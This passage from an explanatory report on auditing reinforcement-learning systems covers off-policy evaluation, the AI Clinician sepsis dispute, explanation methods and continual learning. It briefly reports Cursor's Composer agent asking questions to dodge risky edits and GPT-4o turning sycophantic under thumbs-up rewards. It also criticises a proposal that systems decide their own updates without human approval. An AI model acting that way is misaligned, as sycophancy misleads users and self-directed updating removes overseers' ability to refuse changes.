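| Can a compressed log restore the original exactly? | Yes, though the file was larger than with ordinary compression |
| Do the rules cover the states that come up? | Mostly, 98.3% of steps in the pole task and 95.7% in the pendulum task |
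| Do agents with similar rules act alike? | No, two pole agents agreed on 51.4% of fresh states |
| Does a policy built from the combined rules perform well? | Not in the pole task, where it scored 206 out of 500 and the original agents averaged 331 |
| Are estimates of future reward good enough to choose actions by? | No, a policy that used them scored 9 out of 500 in the pole task |

In the fourth result, the two agents' rule sets shared 77 conditions and gave the same action for each. Yet the agents agreed on only 51.4% of fresh states, about what choosing at random between their two possible actions would produce. An auditor who compared only the rules would have wrongly concluded that the agents behaved alike.

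One agent scored 500 and the other 131, so this is not an example of policies with equal returns. Liu also suspects that four ranges per measurement are too coarse, because agents can share a rule for a broad condition and still act differently in many of the states it covers.

In the pendulum task, the combined rules at first scored −443, close to the worst possible score of −500. Liu had extracted them from training, when the agents still chose their actions partly at random, but in the final test the agents always took their preferred action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from preferred actions, the score rose to −142. An auditor therefore needs to examine a policy in the mode in which it will run.

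The exact replay lets an auditor trust the log, but the auditor can't learn from it why the agent acted as it did or how a different policy would have performed.

### Methods for explaining decisions

Feature importance methods estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. One common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a driving policy brakes with probability 0.2 given no inputs, 0.5 given only its speed, 0.6 given only the distance to the car ahead, and 0.8 given both. Speed raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Distance raises it by 0.4 or 0.3, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

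A ranking of this kind can look more definite than it is. Gross and colleagues used a different importance measure, based on how much small changes to each input would affect the network's output, and got different rankings for taxi policies that behaved identically. For instance, one policy relied more on fuel than on the taxi's east–west position, while another relied more on the position. An auditor would want the rankings to predict which policies would fail on longer tasks, but the researchers did not test whether they could.

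Another approach compares the value the system assigns to the action it took with the value of an alternative. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, combined this with a search for influential training cases. They trained a simulated car whose policy was a table, so they could replay its entire training log with chosen records removed. In one state, the car steered left and braked because its table rated this 6.14 points higher than accelerating straight ahead. After the researchers removed one record from training episode 435, in which the car had gone straight and left the road, going straight was rated 1.49 points higher.

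Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions this way. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or just the penalties attached to them, made the car switch to the alternative they were asking about. An engineer can look up those experiences and judge whether they were a sensible basis for the decision.

The method has limits even for a table. Many of the car's choices on the full route were near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the best two actions, so small edits to the log could easily change them. Editing the log also doesn't show what would have happened if the car had never left the road in episode 435, because the car would then have explored differently and collected other records. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that editing the log and changing the event itself give the same answer when the training data is fixed, but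 not when the learner shapes its own data.

Researchers can only estimate how much a training record influences a neural network's behavior. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates this by comparing the change each record makes to the network with the change that would alter a given action. The method covers only the latest batch of records. *RL-IF* (2026) extends such estimates over several rounds of training, which earlier methods had left largely unexplored.

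Researchers can also train a simpler policy to copy the original, hoping that people can read the copy. Qian and colleagues made decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the original policies. In a moon-landing game, however, a tree matched one policy's action in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Another type of copy matched only 73% of actions but earned nearly twice the original's return. The share of matching actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a copy behaves like the original in the states that matter.

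In the million-branch example, a copy that always chose action 0 would match the policy on 99.9999% of branches and miss the only branch an auditor is looking for.

A copy can also be too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 to 4,200 decision points for each agent. A computer can check properties of such a tree, but no person could keep it all in mind. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes judging readability by how much time and memory a policy takes to run, because user studies are expensive. Those measures would probably flag a tree with 4,200 decision points, but they can't detect unlabeled inputs like those in Ms. Pac-Man.

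### Whether people can tell what an agent is pursuing

User studies test explanations more directly. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent, some saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

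Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to an auditor's in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

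| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced it | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Only the video helped people do better than guessing for every goal. The forecast's advantage came mostly from the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative expected rewards. With the influence map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People assumed that an agent with a given goal would look at the same things they would, which may not be true of a neural network.

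People also misjudged how much the explanations helped them. They rated the sentence describing the next action almost as helpful for understanding the agent as the video, although with the sentence they did barely better than guessing. This is a reason to distrust evaluations that only ask users whether an explanation was clear.

The agent that tried to lose a life most closely resembles a dangerous policy, and only 45 of 100 answers identified it even with the video. The participants were members of the public, not trained monitors or physicians judging advice in their own field. They spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some said the instructions confused them. They were also told the four possible goals in advance, whereas an auditor of a deployed system may have no such list.

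## Why past records may not predict how a new policy performs

People need to know how well a new policy will perform before they rely on it, but in a hospital or a live market they may not want to find out by trying it. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records made under another policy to estimate how the new one would perform. It works well when the two policies act alike and each run contains few decisions. Otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong, and the error may not be apparent from the estimate alone.

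### Reweighting recorded runs

Records show the results of the old policy's choices, not the new one's. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives a recorded run more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. For each decision in the run, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability of taking it. The run's weight is the product of these ratios:

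w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The evaluator multiplies each run's return by its weight and averages the results. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which makes the estimate much steadier but introduces some bias.

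In a hypothetical example, a shop decides twice whether to offer a customer a discount. The old policy offered one half the time, at random, and the new policy would offer one 80% of the time. Each recorded discount therefore multiplies a run's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each recorded full-price decision multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Discounts in the run | Recorded runs | Average return | Weight of each run |
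|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25 | 4 | 2.56 |
| One | 50 | 6 | 0.64 |
| None | 25 | 5 | 0.16 |

The old policy earned 5.25 per customer. The reweighted average is (25 × 2.56 × 4 + 50 × 0.64 × 6 + 25 × 0.16 × 5) / 100 = 4.68, so the shop can reject the new policy without trying it.

The method depends on three conditions. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. The evaluator must know how likely the old policy was to take each action. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. The shop meets all three because it chose at random.

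### How many records still count

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted records at hand:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This equals the number of records if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one record has all the weight. For the shop's 100 runs, it is 100² / 184.96, or about 54.

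Each additional decision multiplies the weights by another factor and makes them more unequal. With ten decisions instead of two, the same two policies would give an effective sample size of about 5 for every 100 runs.

A new policy that makes a fixed choice in each state is even harder to evaluate. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two options ten times in each run. A recorded run then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the new policy on all ten choices. A matching run gets a weight of 1,024, and every other run gets a weight of zero. With 500 recorded runs, there is a 61% chance that none of them match.

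If the new policy's true return is 10, plain importance sampling gives an estimate of 0 when no run matches and 1,024 × 10 / 500 = 20.48 when exactly one does. These errors would average out over many sets of records, but the evaluator has only one set.

Engineers often cap the largest weights so that a few records can't dominate. YouTube uses such a cap when it trains its recommender on past logs. Rawat notes that a live measure got 0.5% worse when YouTube loosened the cap.

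### A pricing simulation with known answers

In live use, nobody knows the true value of a policy that has never run, so it is hard to tell how often off-policy evaluation fails. Rawat tested the method in a simulated market where the true values were known. A firm offers each of 40 customers in turn one of six discounts, from zero to 25%. Customers compare their offer with the average discount so far, so generous early discounts make later customers harder to please.

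The evaluator had to rank six candidate policies using only a log of 500 runs. The best policy, charging full price, had a true value of 3.95, and the worst had a true value of 3.61. Rawat compared three kinds of log. In the first, the firm chose discounts at random. In the second, it mostly followed one short-sighted pricing rule. In the third, each run followed one of seven past policies.

Rawat also compared importance sampling with a fitted-value estimator, a neural network that learns from the log to predict the return each candidate would earn. A third method combined the two. The results are averages over ten repetitions:

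| Measure | Random log | Single-rule log | Varied log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size for the best policy | 1.5 | 1.6 | 69 |
| Fitted-value error for the best policy | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.03 |
| Rank correlation with true value, fitted-value | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation, importance sampling | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |
| Rank correlation, combined method | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
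| Value lost by trusting the fitted-value ranking | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the policies in the right order, and 0 means the order is no better than chance. With the random log, choosing the policy that the fitted-value estimator ranked first lost 0.21, while picking one of the six policies at random would have lost 0.20 on average.

Importance sampling fails on the random log because each run contains so many decisions. This is surprising, since randomized data is usually the best kind. Each candidate policy made 30% of its choices at random. If it spread those evenly over the six discount levels, including full price, it charged full price 75% of the time and chose each other level 5% of the time, whereas the log used each level one-sixth of the time. Each full price in the log then multiplies a run's weight by 4.5, and each other choice multiplies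 it by 0.3. One extra full-price customer out of 40 makes a run count 15 times as much, so the one or two runs with the most full prices outweigh the other 498.

The fitted-value estimator, which doesn't use these weights, fails for a different reason. When the firm picks discounts at random, the average discount settles in the middle of the range. A full-price policy pushes it far lower. The best policy spent 75% of its time at average discounts lower than 99% of those in the random log. The log contained every action but few of the states that the best policy would create, so the network had to extrapolate how customers behave in those states.

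The varied log helps because different past policies produced different average discounts. Under the best policy, the average discount never fell below the first percentile of that log.

This success is limited, though, because one of the seven past policies was the full-price policy itself. A seventh of the 500 runs is about 71, close to the effective sample size of 69, so the estimate for that candidate came largely from records of its own past performance. The one candidate produced by a learning algorithm resembled no past policy and still had an effective sample size of 1.5. Its fitted-value estimate had an error of only −0.01 because the varied log covered the states it visited. Varied logs can therefore help evaluate a new policy, but only through a fitted model that someone has reason to trust.

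### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical case is the AI Clinician, an RL system for sepsis, a condition in which a severe infection causes organs to fail. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American hospital. They sorted patients into 750 states using 48 measurements. The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

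The team built 500 versions and used weighted importance sampling to choose the one with the best worst-case estimate. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Deaths were also lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. No doctor had treated a patient on its advice, so the 98% figure was also an estimate from records.

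A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had published some of the most damaging evidence about this kind of evaluation in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar policy on records from the same hospital database, also with 750 states and 25 dose combinations. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, and only those patients had any weight in the evaluation. By the formula above, the effective sample size can't be larger than the number of patients with weight. Their records were also unusually short, covering about 15 hours when the average was 52. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

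Gottesman and colleagues then evaluated a policy of never giving either drug. Weighted importance sampling ranked it above the doctors, the learned policy and random treatment. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those whom doctors left untreated, and most of them were not very ill.

The other kind of evidence, that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation, was just as weak. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got a convincing U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got the same shape for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends modest doses will appear to match the survivors' doses.

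### What doctors know that the records omit

More records would fix a small effective sample, but they wouldn't ensure the third condition, that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the result. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 50 are sicker and give those 50 a drug. Of the treated patients, 30 survive, and only 20 would have survived without the drug. Of the 50 untreated patients, 45 survive, so the drug looks harmful in the records even though it helped.

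Of the 100 patients, 75 survived under the doctors' decisions, and 65 would have survived if nobody had been treated. But in the records, doctors appear to have treated half of a uniform group, so the evaluator gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient a weight of zero. Since 45 untreated patients survived, the estimated survival without treatment is 2 × 45 / 100, or 90%. The evaluator would conclude that stopping the drug saves 15 lives, when it would lead to 10 more deaths. The effective sample size of 50 looks adequate, but the estimate would still be wrong with a thousand times as many patients and an effective sample size of 50,000.

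This problem has appeared in sepsis research. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that several studies had found high values for a "zero-drug" policy using the same methods they used to justify their RL policies. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that the doctors' score is calculated as if they chose at random among the treatments common in each state. That score will be too low for doctors who know more than the records show.

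The second condition also fails, because nobody knows the probability that a doctor would have chosen each dose. Evaluators have to estimate it from the same records. For these reasons, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation.

### The dispute over the evaluation

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. One of their objections was that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than the doctors. The developers replied the next month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They argued that the zero-drug score is meaningless because it counts only the healthiest patients. They also argued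 that the AI Clinician's own score could not have the same fault, because a bias toward healthy patients would have taught the system to recommend no drugs, and it instead recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

The first argument is right, but it also implies that the method can give a high score to a policy nobody should use. The second shows that the AI Clinician is not a zero-drug policy, but it doesn't show which patients its score was based on. Readers would need the distribution of the weights to determine that.

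Jeter and colleagues' critique took its examples of odd recommendations from a model they had built themselves, using 5,366 patients who all received both drugs, rather than from the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues had a fair complaint about this evidence.

The reply also included some evidence that the recommendations were not unusual. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched the recommended one. That may be enough to study a single decision, but an average patient's record had about 14 steps. If each match has a 5% chance, two in a row happen only once in 400 times.

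The developers described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on new patients.

### Later evaluations and trials

Eight years after the first paper, no trial has shown whether the AI Clinician helps patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* is an official summary of a British study that received a favorable ethics opinion in January 2022. The plan was to run the system in shadow mode in two hospital groups, without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registration for the next study, off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations in the first one. The next study was to test whether the system could run in real time at the bedside, with 64 participants in four intensive-care units, before a later randomized trial. Another copy of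 the *AI Clinician XP2* entry lists a planned finish in June 2023, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown."

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) mainly checked the AI Clinician against a set of clinical hazards, but it also reported new off-policy values, estimated from past records, of 99.5 for the system and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, the first value would mean that almost no patients die and the second that about half do. In the original training records, about four in five patients survived. An auditor can see from this comparison, without using statistics, that the values can't be forecasts of survival.

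Newer sepsis policies have larger effective samples, but these are still small relative to the data. In *Smart Imitator* (2025), seven learned policies had effective sample sizes between 80 and 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the doctors' policy. All seven had lower estimated mortality than the doctors, but four also had a lower off-policy value, which indicates worse performance. At least one of these measures is therefore unreliable for judging whether a policy is better than current care.

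Other recent studies also project benefits from past records. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) discusses a study of more than 14,000 patients, which projected that an RL policy for timing a vasopressor would cut the odds of death by 19%. By a standard sensitivity formula, an unrecorded factor could explain away all of that benefit if it had a modest link, a risk ratio of about 1.46, to both the treatment and death. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents its policy for steroid doses only as a source of hypotheses. Two reviews from May and June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, call for tests on new patients before anyone deploys such systems.

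*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) checked an off-policy result against expert judgment. The study examined a model that recommends sepsis treatments by comparing each patient with similar past patients. The model isn't an RL system, but the study evaluated it in the same way. Using weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients, the study estimated that the model scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors, a statistically significant gain. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored an estimated 2.98 points lower than the doctors. That deficit could be due to chance, but the model's performance relative to the doctors was significantly worse for these patients than for the others.

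Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six complex cases. Always following the model would have given the best treatment 31.8% of the time, while doctors working without it chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. The experts rated decisions, not outcomes, and the cases were deliberately hard. Even so, the model had a good average score but gave poor advice for the patients whose doctors most needed help.

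### Why simulators leave a gap of their own

A simulator avoids the problem of matching records because evaluators can run any policy in it as often as they like. But the rules for simulating patients, customers or drivers usually come from past records, so where nobody tried an action, its simulated result is a guess. Training makes this worse, because a policy trained to get the highest score will tend to favor actions whose results are overestimated.

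Gottesman and colleagues got an implausibly high estimate when they used a simulated model of sepsis patients to evaluate a learned treatment policy. The doctors' policy scored about 30. A policy that saved every patient would score about 50 at the current average length of stay, because later rewards count for less. The model gave the learned policy about 70. To reach that score, the policy would have had to prevent every death and also cut the average stay from 52 hours to less than 24.

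Developers usually check a simulator against real outcomes under the old policy. The AI Clinician's developers simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the real figure of 22.5%. The close match shows that the simulator reproduces what doctors did, but it is weak evidence of what would happen under doses they rarely gave. The German factory's heating simulator also did well in a short check but overestimated the learned policy's performance.

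A simulator can also leave out people's reactions. Alibaba trained its ad bidder on replayed auctions, where it could try any bid. Rawat reports that a version trained to bid for each advertiser separately raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% in a live test on ten advertisers who didn't compete for the same keywords. Across a thousand competing advertisers, the gain was 6%, because each bidder's choices changed the prices the others faced. When Alibaba also rewarded the bidders for their combined results, the gain rose to 13%.

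Gazi and colleagues observe that deep RL has done best where developers had an accurate simulator and the task stayed much the same after release. In health apps, each new group of users differs from the last and the technology changes within a few years, so a simulator that was accurate for one release may not be for the next. Festor and colleagues note that no high-performance simulator exists for sepsis.

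### What a log must contain

An auditor can't repair most of these problems after the fact, but engineers can prevent some of them by deciding in advance what to record:

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The probability of the action taken, and ideally of the alternatives | Without it, the weights rest on guesses about the old policy |
| The state exactly as the system received it | A later, corrected version may lead to a different action |
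| When each measurement was made and when it became available | Otherwise the new policy may get credit for using information nobody had yet |
| The version of the policy, with its settings | The probabilities belong to that version only |
| The action the system chose and the one that took effect | A person or a guardrail may have replaced it |
| The reward and the outcomes the owners care about | A policy can raise the first while harming the second |

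YouTube already records the probability with which it showed each recommendation. Timing matters especially in medicine. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Clinician used some laboratory results before doctors would have had them. For this reason, a September 2026 review of heart-pump decisions, *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, recommends recording both when a test was taken and when its result became available. It also recommends reporting the effective sample size beside every estimated value, and that a policy give no recommendation where the records contain no comparable cases.

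Recording probabilities helps only if the old policy sometimes varied its choices. A dispatcher that always makes the highest-scoring assignment gives every alternative a probability of zero, so reweighting the records cannot show how those alternatives would have performed. To find out, its owners would have to randomize a small share of decisions where mistakes do little harm, or use different policies at different times, as in the pricing simulation.

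Statistical tests of the log also cannot settle whether the recorded state omits something that doctors were acting on, because that is a question about medicine. Gottesman and colleagues advise asking experienced clinicians to look at the recorded state and judge whether they could make the decision from it.

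## Systems that keep learning after release, or learn alongside others

Even a sound audit describes only the policy the auditor examined, under the conditions at the time. Some companies replace the policy within hours, while others keep the same policy as the customers, prices or machines around it change.

### How an audited policy goes out of date

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four kinds of change that can follow a release:

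- The world changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons, worn machinery or a market shift.
- The policy's own actions change the world. A system that keeps recommending one kind of content can alter what its users like.
- The owners revise the goal, for example by adding a safety limit.
- Situations come up that training never covered, including rare disasters.

All four can affect a frozen policy. Under continual learning, as at DiDi, the policy's own parameters change too.

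The second kind of change creates a feedback loop, in which a system's past decisions shape the data that people later use to judge it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded arrests. Such software need not use RL, but the loop works the same way. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but last year's records show 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide 100 patrols in that proportion and each patrol makes one arrest, this year's records will again show 60 and 40. An auditor who compared the software's forecast with the new records would find a perfect match, even though the forecast wrongly showed more crime in the first district.

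### Lyft's matching system

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, introduced a matching system in 2021 that updates itself while it runs. Like DiDi's dispatcher, it estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that place and time is $225. Every few seconds, the system matches riders with drivers and revises its estimates from the results.

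The estimates can change quickly. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to about that level several days later.

Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep learning for this job because they considered it too opaque for real-time use in such a critical system. Their estimates are instead weighted sums of separate values for factors such as area, time and vehicle type, so an engineer who sees an odd estimate can look up which factor produced it.

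Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off in every region for a month. Giving it to half of the users would not have worked, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. While the new system was on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimates the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers also benefited, but their table of results includes no measure of drivers' pay.

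The estimates kept changing during the month, so Lyft was testing a learning procedure rather than one fixed policy. The results are good evidence about conditions like that month's, but weaker evidence about what the system will learn after Lyft changes its fares or driver bonuses. Azagirre and colleagues note that the system learns from any change in its surroundings, so another team's decision can alter the matches even if nobody changes the matching software. A monitor would need to know what other teams are doing.

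### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

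0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favors showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor's training method needs data from the policy it is about to update, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and records how they respond. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If Cursor released a new version every two hours, it would release 84 during a week-long audit of a single version. Each version would handle about 33 million requests.

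In the later post on Composer, Cursor's coding agent, Jackson and colleagues write that each new version goes through automated tests and reaches users only if the results are good. But monitoring revealed Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, which suggests that the tests had not caught it.

### How much a policy changes between updates

One way to measure how much a policy's behavior has changed between versions is to count how often its preferred action differs across a set of states. A new version number does not indicate the size of the change.

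*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each update changed the preferred actions of agents learning to play Atari video games. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states, even though it used only 32 recorded steps. The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates this much change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states although scores had stopped improving, so much of this "policy churn" was not improvement.

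Churn happens largely because a neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update meant to correct the action in one state can change the action in others. When Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a simpler linear function partway through training, churn dropped sharply. Lyft's weighted sums may also produce less churn than a deep network would, though each value in them still affects many places and times.

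*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) reports churn in several other common RL methods. One of them, PPO, limits how far an update can move the policy's action probabilities, but only in the states in the current batch of training data. The policy can move further in other states without triggering the limit. An auditor should not assume that a small permitted update leaves behavior in those other states almost unchanged.

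Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalizing changes in the network's outputs for states outside the batch. This often improved performance too. For a simulated four-legged robot controlled by an enlarged network, average return rose from 3,014 to 4,917.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) reports the most recent measurements of churn, the share of states in which the preferred action changes from one policy to the next. It compared successive policies on 2,048 recently visited states. Across ten Atari games, churn started high and fell as the policies settled. Schaul and colleagues saw this decline in only one of their two types of agent, so a monitor can't assume that churn will fade.

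Park's measure is easy to compute, because it only requires running both policies on the same states. A company could apply it to a fixed set of safety-critical states before each release. The result would still need interpretation, since many changes may be switches between actions of nearly equal value, while a single change in a rare state could be dangerous. The published accounts of Lyft's system and Cursor Tab don't include any such measurement, and the Atari figures can't substitute for one.

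### The case for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should keep learning if the world is too complex for it to have found the best policy in training and it still receives a reliable reward signal. Under those conditions, they say, a frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it, and then starts to get worse again. They accept that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn.

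The researchers demonstrate the problem with a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright and hold there. In the ordinary version, a policy frozen late in training did as well as one that kept learning. In another version, the joint gradually rusted, so the motor needed more force. The frozen policies failed as friction increased, while the learning policy adapted. Because the researchers chose how fast the joint rusted, the test doesn't show how soon a frozen policy would fail in a real system.

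They also cite Lyft and Cursor as successes of continual learning. Both companies saw real gains from RL, but neither compared a policy that kept learning with a frozen copy of the same policy, so the results don't show how much would have been lost by freezing the policy afterward. Lyft compared its RL policy with its earlier matching system, which did not look ahead. Cursor compared a new Tab model with the previous one and found that it made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer unwanted suggestions.

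Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy becomes less safe as conditions change, and that relying on people to retrain it carries its own risks. A learning system could also adapt when safety rules change. Some people consider a fixed policy safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. For learning systems, Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous checks on performance and safety limits, with a fallback policy ready if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

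Behdin and colleagues are right that leaving a policy alone is not automatically safe. That is a reason to update it, but a company can still require a person to approve each new version. The researchers object that this ties updates to human knowledge and timing, and they would prefer the system to decide for itself when and how to change. That would remove a point at which a trained monitor could refuse an update.

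Behdin and colleagues' condition that the reward be trustworthy also excludes more systems than it may seem to. They give click-through rates and accepted suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. Those signals are easy to record accurately, but so were the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. If the reward favors harmful behavior, continual learning will keep reinforcing that behavior after release.

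### What it takes to check every update

Checking only the average score after an update can miss new errors. Suppose an old version answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 850. The replacement may have gained 90 correct answers and lost 40. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the lost answers negative flips and measures them as a share of the answers the old version got right, here 40/800, or 5%. The study concerns language models in general, not just those trained by RL. It found no signal that reliably predicts which answers will flip, so an auditor can't rely on one to choose which answers to check.

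Frequent updates also give even a good check many chances to fail. For example, if a company proposed 84 updates a week, one in ten were harmful, and its check passed 5% of the harmful ones, it would release about 22 harmful updates a year. A stricter check would let fewer through but would need more test runs or block more useful updates.

In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) measured this tradeoff in a simulation. A simple robot learned to push ten objects, some easier to move than others. It began with two and then had to learn the other eight one at a time. To pass the check, an updated policy had to do better on the new object without losing more than five percentage points on protected old ones.

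The number of trials needed depended heavily on the statistical method. A standard method that assumes the widest possible variation requires 4,229 paired trials for each comparison, even if the old and new policies get identical results on the old objects. With three comparisons and two policies, one update requires 25,374 trials. A second method counts how often the two policies get different results on the same trial. If they never differ, it requires only 117 pairs to show that the robot has kept an old skill.

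These numbers grow with each attempt because the method spreads a fixed 5% risk of error over all future checks. By Ma and Wu's formulas, the 84th update would need about 11,300 pairs per comparison with the first method and about 290 with the second.

In the main experiment, each check could use up to 2,000 trials:

| Way of handling updates | Updates adopted | Useful chances missed | Final success rate | Loss on old objects |
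|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train on the new object only, no check | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Also retrain on old examples, no check | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Check by the first method | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Check by the second method | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

A missed chance is a round in which at least one proposed update met every requirement but the robot adopted none that did. The first method never approved an update, so its lack of harmful releases is no evidence that it can tell good updates from harmful ones. The second method also released nothing that broke the requirements, but it missed most of the chances to adopt a useful update. Training only on new objects, without checking the updates, did worse than freezing the policy.

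The best results came from retraining on old examples without a check. This was an easy case, because the robot always knew which object it had, and learning one did not have to interfere with learning another. Ma and Wu do not claim that the result carries over to physical robots. The result does show that a company can make fewer bad updates by training better, which may cost less than catching them all afterward.

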